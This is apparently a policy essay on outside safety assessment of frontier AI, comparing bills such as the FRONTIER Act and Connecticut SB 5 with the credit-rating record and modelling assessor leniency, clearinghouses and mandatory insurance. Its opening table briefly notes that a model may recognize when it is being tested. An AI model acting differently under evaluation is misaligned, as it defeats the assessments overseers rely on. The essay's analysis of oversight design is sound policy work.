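| Clients can shop for a simple grade | Absent | Evaluators publish different kinds of findings; developers have shopped only for leaderboard scores |
| The law rewards a good verdict | Partial | Connecticut's pilot would give certificates weight in court, but few other rules depend on a pass |
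| Past losses are a poor guide to the risk | Strong | The agencies had loan records, while evaluators have no AI catastrophes to study |
| Harm reaches people who did not buy the product | Strong | A rogue model can attack strangers, and its buyer may lose nothing |
| The client can shut the assessor out | Strong | Agencies could still rate from public information; evaluators cannot test an unreleased model without permission |
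| The client can prepare for the test | Strong | Banks designed deals to pass S&P's software; developers can tune a model for a test, and the model itself may recognize one |

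## Laws and proposals for outside AI assessment, judged by the ratings record

An AI law creates a regulatory license, like the one AAA ratings carried, if a developer benefits from a favorable verdict even when nobody believes the verdict. Few laws enacted as of December 2026 do this, and Connecticut's pilot is the main exception. The most detailed federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create only a weak license.

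| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who picks and pays the assessor | What a favorable verdict buys | Regulatory license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No audit required; developers report any use of outside evaluators | Good publicity | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | No audit required | Good publicity | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | The developer hires an auditor | Good publicity | None |
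| EU Code of Practice | In use by developers that signed it | The developer | Some help in showing compliance with the EU's AI Act | Weak |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Enacted; pilot lasting several years | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Help in court | Moderate |
| California SB 813 | Failed | The developer, from accredited private bodies | A shield from lawsuits over harm | Strong |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | In committee | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | Good publicity | None |
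| FRONTIER Act, assessment by an IVO | In committee | The developer picks a licensed IVO; the bill is silent on who pays | Less risk of public criticism or an emergency order | Weak |

### Certificates that help in court

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected AI developers from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they harm, if they met standards set by a private organization that the state attorney general had accredited. A developer facing a 1 percent chance each year of a $2 billion judgment would save an average of $20 million a year from this protection, even if everyone knew the certificate was no evidence of safety. It could pay a lenient organization $5 million for certification and still save far more than it spent.

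Weil adds that developers who can be sued have a reason to reduce risk by any method that costs less than the harm it prevents, while those with a shield have a reason to do only what the certificate requires. He expects similar bills to return.

Connecticut's law is milder, because a certificate would help a company in court without ending the case. If it cut the developer's chance of losing by a quarter, it would be worth $5 million a year in the same example, which is still ample reason to shop for a lenient IVO. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and five firms competing for a few large clients would have good reason to be lenient.

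The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has a different weakness. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that might cause large-scale harm, but they choose the evaluators and may go without if an early search finds nobody suitable. Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act, but that benefit comes from following the whole code, so one evaluator's good opinion has little legal value.

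### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The federal bill would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every year, the developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the plan. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, so Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, could not audit OpenAI.

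A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the plan is good enough, assess the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards, and report at least every six months.

Several provisions would block tricks that banks used. The IVO must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one and try another firm. Bolton and colleagues recommended compulsory disclosure for the same reason. The developer must give the IVO the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and the IVO must describe any material limits on its access. The public would see a redacted version, but federal officials could read the full report, and Commerce could review redactions that seemed too broad. METR's readers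 had no such outside review when Anthropic redacted the evidence on how fast it was speeding up.

The bill gives developers no liability shield and does not make them wait for an IVO's approval before releasing a model. A developer would meet its duty to be assessed whether its report was damning or glowing. This is the main difference from the ratings rules, under which banks needed high grades and had little use for low ones.

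Developers would still have reason to want a favorable verdict. An independent verification organization (IVO) that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use. For lesser problems, the developer must explain how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations. Whether it must carry them out depends on rules that Commerce would have to write. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

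The standard for passing is very loose, because an IVO need only judge that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is under 10 percent. If the IVO accepts a forecast of $200 billion in benefits, the model passes at anything under 20 percent. An IVO that wanted to please its client could therefore accept a higher forecast without altering any test results. S&P, by contrast, published limits on the chance of default for each grade, so Griffin and Tang could show that it had exceeded them.

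In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a contributor from Fathom compares independent verification to a crash test of the products themselves. The federal bill describes something closer to a review of the developer's case. License applicants must propose benchmarks and methods, but the bill does not require an IVO to run its own tests on every model. Commerce could add that requirement in its rules. If it does not, IVOs could rely on the developer's evidence much as rating agencies relied on the bank's loan file.

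The developer would also keep some power over its IVO. The House bill does not limit how often a developer may change IVOs, so an IVO that reported an imminent risk could lose the client. The bill bans fees that depend on results for the yearly audit, but the section on IVOs does not repeat the ban. However, the bill requires Commerce to write conflict-of-interest rules and to make IVOs report their funding sources and revenue, which could show how much of an IVO's income comes from each developer.

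The bill would make licensed IVOs immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost its business in such a catastrophe could not sue the IVO that had cleared the model. The immunity would probably also rule out anything like the Justice Department's cases against S&P and Moody's, which cost the two firms more than $2.2 billion. Without immunity, an evaluator with twenty employees might refuse the work because it could not survive a billion-dollar claim. But immunity would also remove one of the few penalties that rating agencies eventually faced.

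The bill's future is uncertain. Its main sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

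The July rewrite would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

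### Would the government revoke a license?

Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill both draw on what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", an idea she developed partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In such a market, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Supporters argue that legislators write rules too slowly for AI and that agencies understand the models less well than specialists do. The newsletter Policy Gradients praises the FRONTIER Act for using the expertise and competitive incentives of the industry's specialists while Commerce sets the licensing criteria.

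Supporters count on the threat of losing their licenses to keep IVOs strict. The bill gives that threat some force by requiring Commerce to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

Whether that would deter IVOs from writing lenient reports depends on how often Commerce catches them. Suppose a license is worth $50 million to an IVO in future profits, and a lenient report keeps a client worth $2 million. Leniency is then profitable unless it carries at least a 4 percent chance of losing the license (2 ÷ 50). Catastrophes alone would not expose enough lenient reports, because a lenient verdict on a rare risk nearly always looks right. But Commerce could order a second assessment to validate the first. If it did this for one report in ten, and the second assessment exposed half of the lenient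 verdicts, the chance of getting caught would be 5 percent, which is just enough.

This is the bill's closest equivalent to the re-checks that improved pollution audits in Gujarat, and it seems to me­rit more attention than the license itself. The bill leaves the number of second assessments to Commerce, and two other problems could make them less effective:

- The second IVO would compete in the same market and might have relaxed its own standards, as both Moody's and S&P did.
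- Commerce might hesitate to punish an IVO that developers need. If only three have enough staff for the largest developers, closing one could leave its clients unable to obey the law. If Commerce revoked the license in one proven case out of four, the 5 percent chance would drop to 1.25 percent, and leniency would pay again.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X, discusses the risk of the same shortage from the developers' point of view. It compares the bill to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months.

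Commerce would also need people who can recognize a lenient report. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill provides for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in only one line, in its definitions. That official would write the licensing rules, oversee the IVOs and receive reports of safety incidents. The bill sets no budget for this work, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

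### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

Assessors can win clients by being lenient only if clients can choose their assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. The body resembles the board that Franken and Wicker proposed for credit ratings, but adds a common fund.

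The fund would make it harder for a developer to punish an evaluator for a harsh report. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million into it and ten evaluators each receive $5 million. If one developer leaves over a harsh report, every evaluator loses $1 million, whether or not it wrote the report. Under today's contracts, the evaluator that wrote the report could lose everything that developer pays it, as well as access to the developer's models.

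The evidence for assignment is encouraging but limited. The Gujarat trial combined assignment with other changes, and the SEC never set up the Franken board. But state insurance regulators do choose the firms that estimate losses on insurers' mortgage securities, so a public body can evidently choose the assessors of a complicated product.

The fee is the weakest part of the AI proposal. If joining is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can stay out, and one that joins can threaten to leave. The clearinghouse would work much better alongside a requirement like the FRONTIER Act's that the largest developers accept an assessor and give it access.

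Random assignment also needs enough qualified firms. An evaluator that is good at finding security flaws may know nothing about pathogens, so the clearinghouse would have to choose among specialists in each danger. If only two or three firms can test for biological weapons, the developer can guess which one it will be assigned and will soon be assigned the same firm again. Dyess raised a similar problem about small rating agencies.

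The clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight. But a government that controlled the clearinghouse could still assign an undemanding auditor to a company it favored.

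### Making insurers the clients

Weil would change the assessor's client by requiring developers to carry liability insurance for harm they cause to others. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but they would then answer to a company that pays when they underestimate a risk. If the insurer overestimates the risk, its price is too high and it loses the customer. The insurer also has a reason to monitor the developer throughout the policy, and it can insist on fixes. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay, but would not have to judge AI models.

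Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which others cite in favor of IVOs. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, much as issuers pay for credit ratings. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, which is less often true of AI agents. Weil also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to test vehicles. One of its ratings covers how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians. Insurers care about harm to these strangers to the car's owner because they pay the claims.

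Skeptics doubt that anyone can price a risk with so little history. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there were loss records, and that a 1957 American law created pools to insure nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure, which would reward developers for making their models easier to evaluate.

A harder objection comes from American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, which had sold credit default swaps covering tens of billions of dollars of AAA slices of CDOs. AIG misjudged those slices even though its own money was at stake, and the Federal Reserve had to rescue it in September 2008. Weil concedes that insurers must also hold enough capital to cover the losses they insure. AIG held very little capital against its swaps, which it sold outside ordinary insurance regulation, so his version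 of insurance might have done better. But the case shows that a firm can be careless with its own money when losses seem unlikely and premiums keep coming in.

A regulatory license could also reappear in the rules for insurers. Regulators would have to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against its AI policies, and they might base the requirement on an outside assessment of the developer. The insurer would then have a reason to want a generous assessment, as insurers that buy privately rated bonds do now.

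Weil accepts that no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, noting that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For losses beyond what insurers can cover, he suggests making every frontier developer liable for a share of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American law does with nuclear reactors. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. He argues that insurers would reduce extreme risks indirectly, because the containment and monitoring that prevent an ordinary breach also help prevent a disaster.

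### One developer under three arrangements

Suppose a developer's new agent has a 4 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to strangers, who would be unlikely to recover their losses in court. Better containment would cost $8 million a year and cut the chance to 2 percent, preventing an average of $10 million of damage a year. The containment is worth having, but the developer will add it only if it has to. Suppose also that the law requires the containment whenever an assessor estimates the risk at 3 percent or more.

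Three firms can do the assessment. Each makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Firms A and B are right on average. Firm C subtracts 1 percentage point from its estimates to win clients.

When the developer can choose its assessor, it hires Firm C, whose estimates average 3 percent. Half the time, the estimate is under the limit and the developer skips the containment.

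Under random assignment, Firm C gets the job a third of the time. Firms A and B each wrongly clear the developer in 16 percent of cases, and the overall rate is about 27 percent. If Firm C stops shading its estimates in the developer's favor because leniency no longer wins work, the overall rate falls to 16 percent.

An insurer that must pay for the $500 million of damage avoids Firm C. It hires both A and B and averages their estimates, which cuts the chance of a wrong clearance from 16 to 8 percent. Containment saves the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims, so this improvement is worth about $800,000 a year, more than the $500,000 cost of a second report.

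The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a mistake that all three firms share. For example, they might all assume that agents cannot talk to each other, which makes their estimates another 2 points too low.

| Who picks the assessor | Chance that the developer skips the containment | Average avoidable damage per year | Chance if all firms share a 2-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
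| The developer | 50% | $5.0 million | 98% |
| A random draw | 27% | $2.7 million | 89% |
| An insurer | 8% | $0.8 million | 92% |

The insurer does best by far when a firm is biased, but no better than the random draw when the mistake is shared. Averaging two wrong estimates only makes the insurer more confident in them. It will learn from its first claim, but with a 4 percent chance of a claim each year, that takes 25 years on average. The agencies' mistake about house prices was of this kind, and changing who hired them would probably not have corrected it.

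The insurer also has almost no financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cause far more damage than it can pay for. Suppose the model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the insurer has only $2 billion to pay claims. A safeguard that costs $50 million and halves this chance prevents an average of $500 million of damage a year, but it saves the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer will not ask for it. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act is at least supposed to consider the full $1 trillion of damage, so mandatory insurance would work better as an addition to licensed verifiers than as a replacement.

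### Government testers

A public body doesn't need developers' fees, and a developer cannot hire a rival to replace it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X. Congress has considered something more modest. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June that the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI, the federal testing center, into law with $100 million a year for three years. That budget is small for the job, since METR alone raised well over half as much in six months.

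Public assessors have a mixed record. Insurance regulators' staff were stricter than the agencies on private ratings, but federal bank regulators underestimated the danger in both house prices and CDOs. Public bodies may be less open to financial influence than private assessors, but no better at foreseeing a new kind of failure.

Their usefulness also depends on their access, as the UK institute's experience with Mythos 5.1 showed. Officials can also have conflicts of interest. Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses IVOs. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current secretary's family influenced his handling of chip exports. An inquiry is not proof, but it is a reason to have someone outside the department check its decisions. The bill gives part of that job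 to Congress's auditors, who would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

### Rules on conflicts and disclosure

The easiest remedy is to make assessors disclose their conflicts and describe their methods. Evaluators have begun to do this through AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The FRONTIER Act would make some of this disclosure compulsory by requiring yearly audit reports to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the information reviewed.

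Disclosure can be a weak remedy, since everyone in the bond market already knew who paid the rating agencies and investors hardly adjusted their prices for it. It is more useful when it reveals something readers could not have guessed, such as the share of an evaluator's income that comes from the company it assessed, or the questions the evaluator was not allowed to ask.

Utah legislators are weighing mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. He has an interest in delay, since his members would be audited, but the point is sound. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals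 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could catch a false report because they and the auditors measured the same dust in the same units. Until two AI evaluators can assess the same safeguard and expect to get the same answer, a regulator that orders a second assessment will have trouble telling a lenient firm from one that measured something else.
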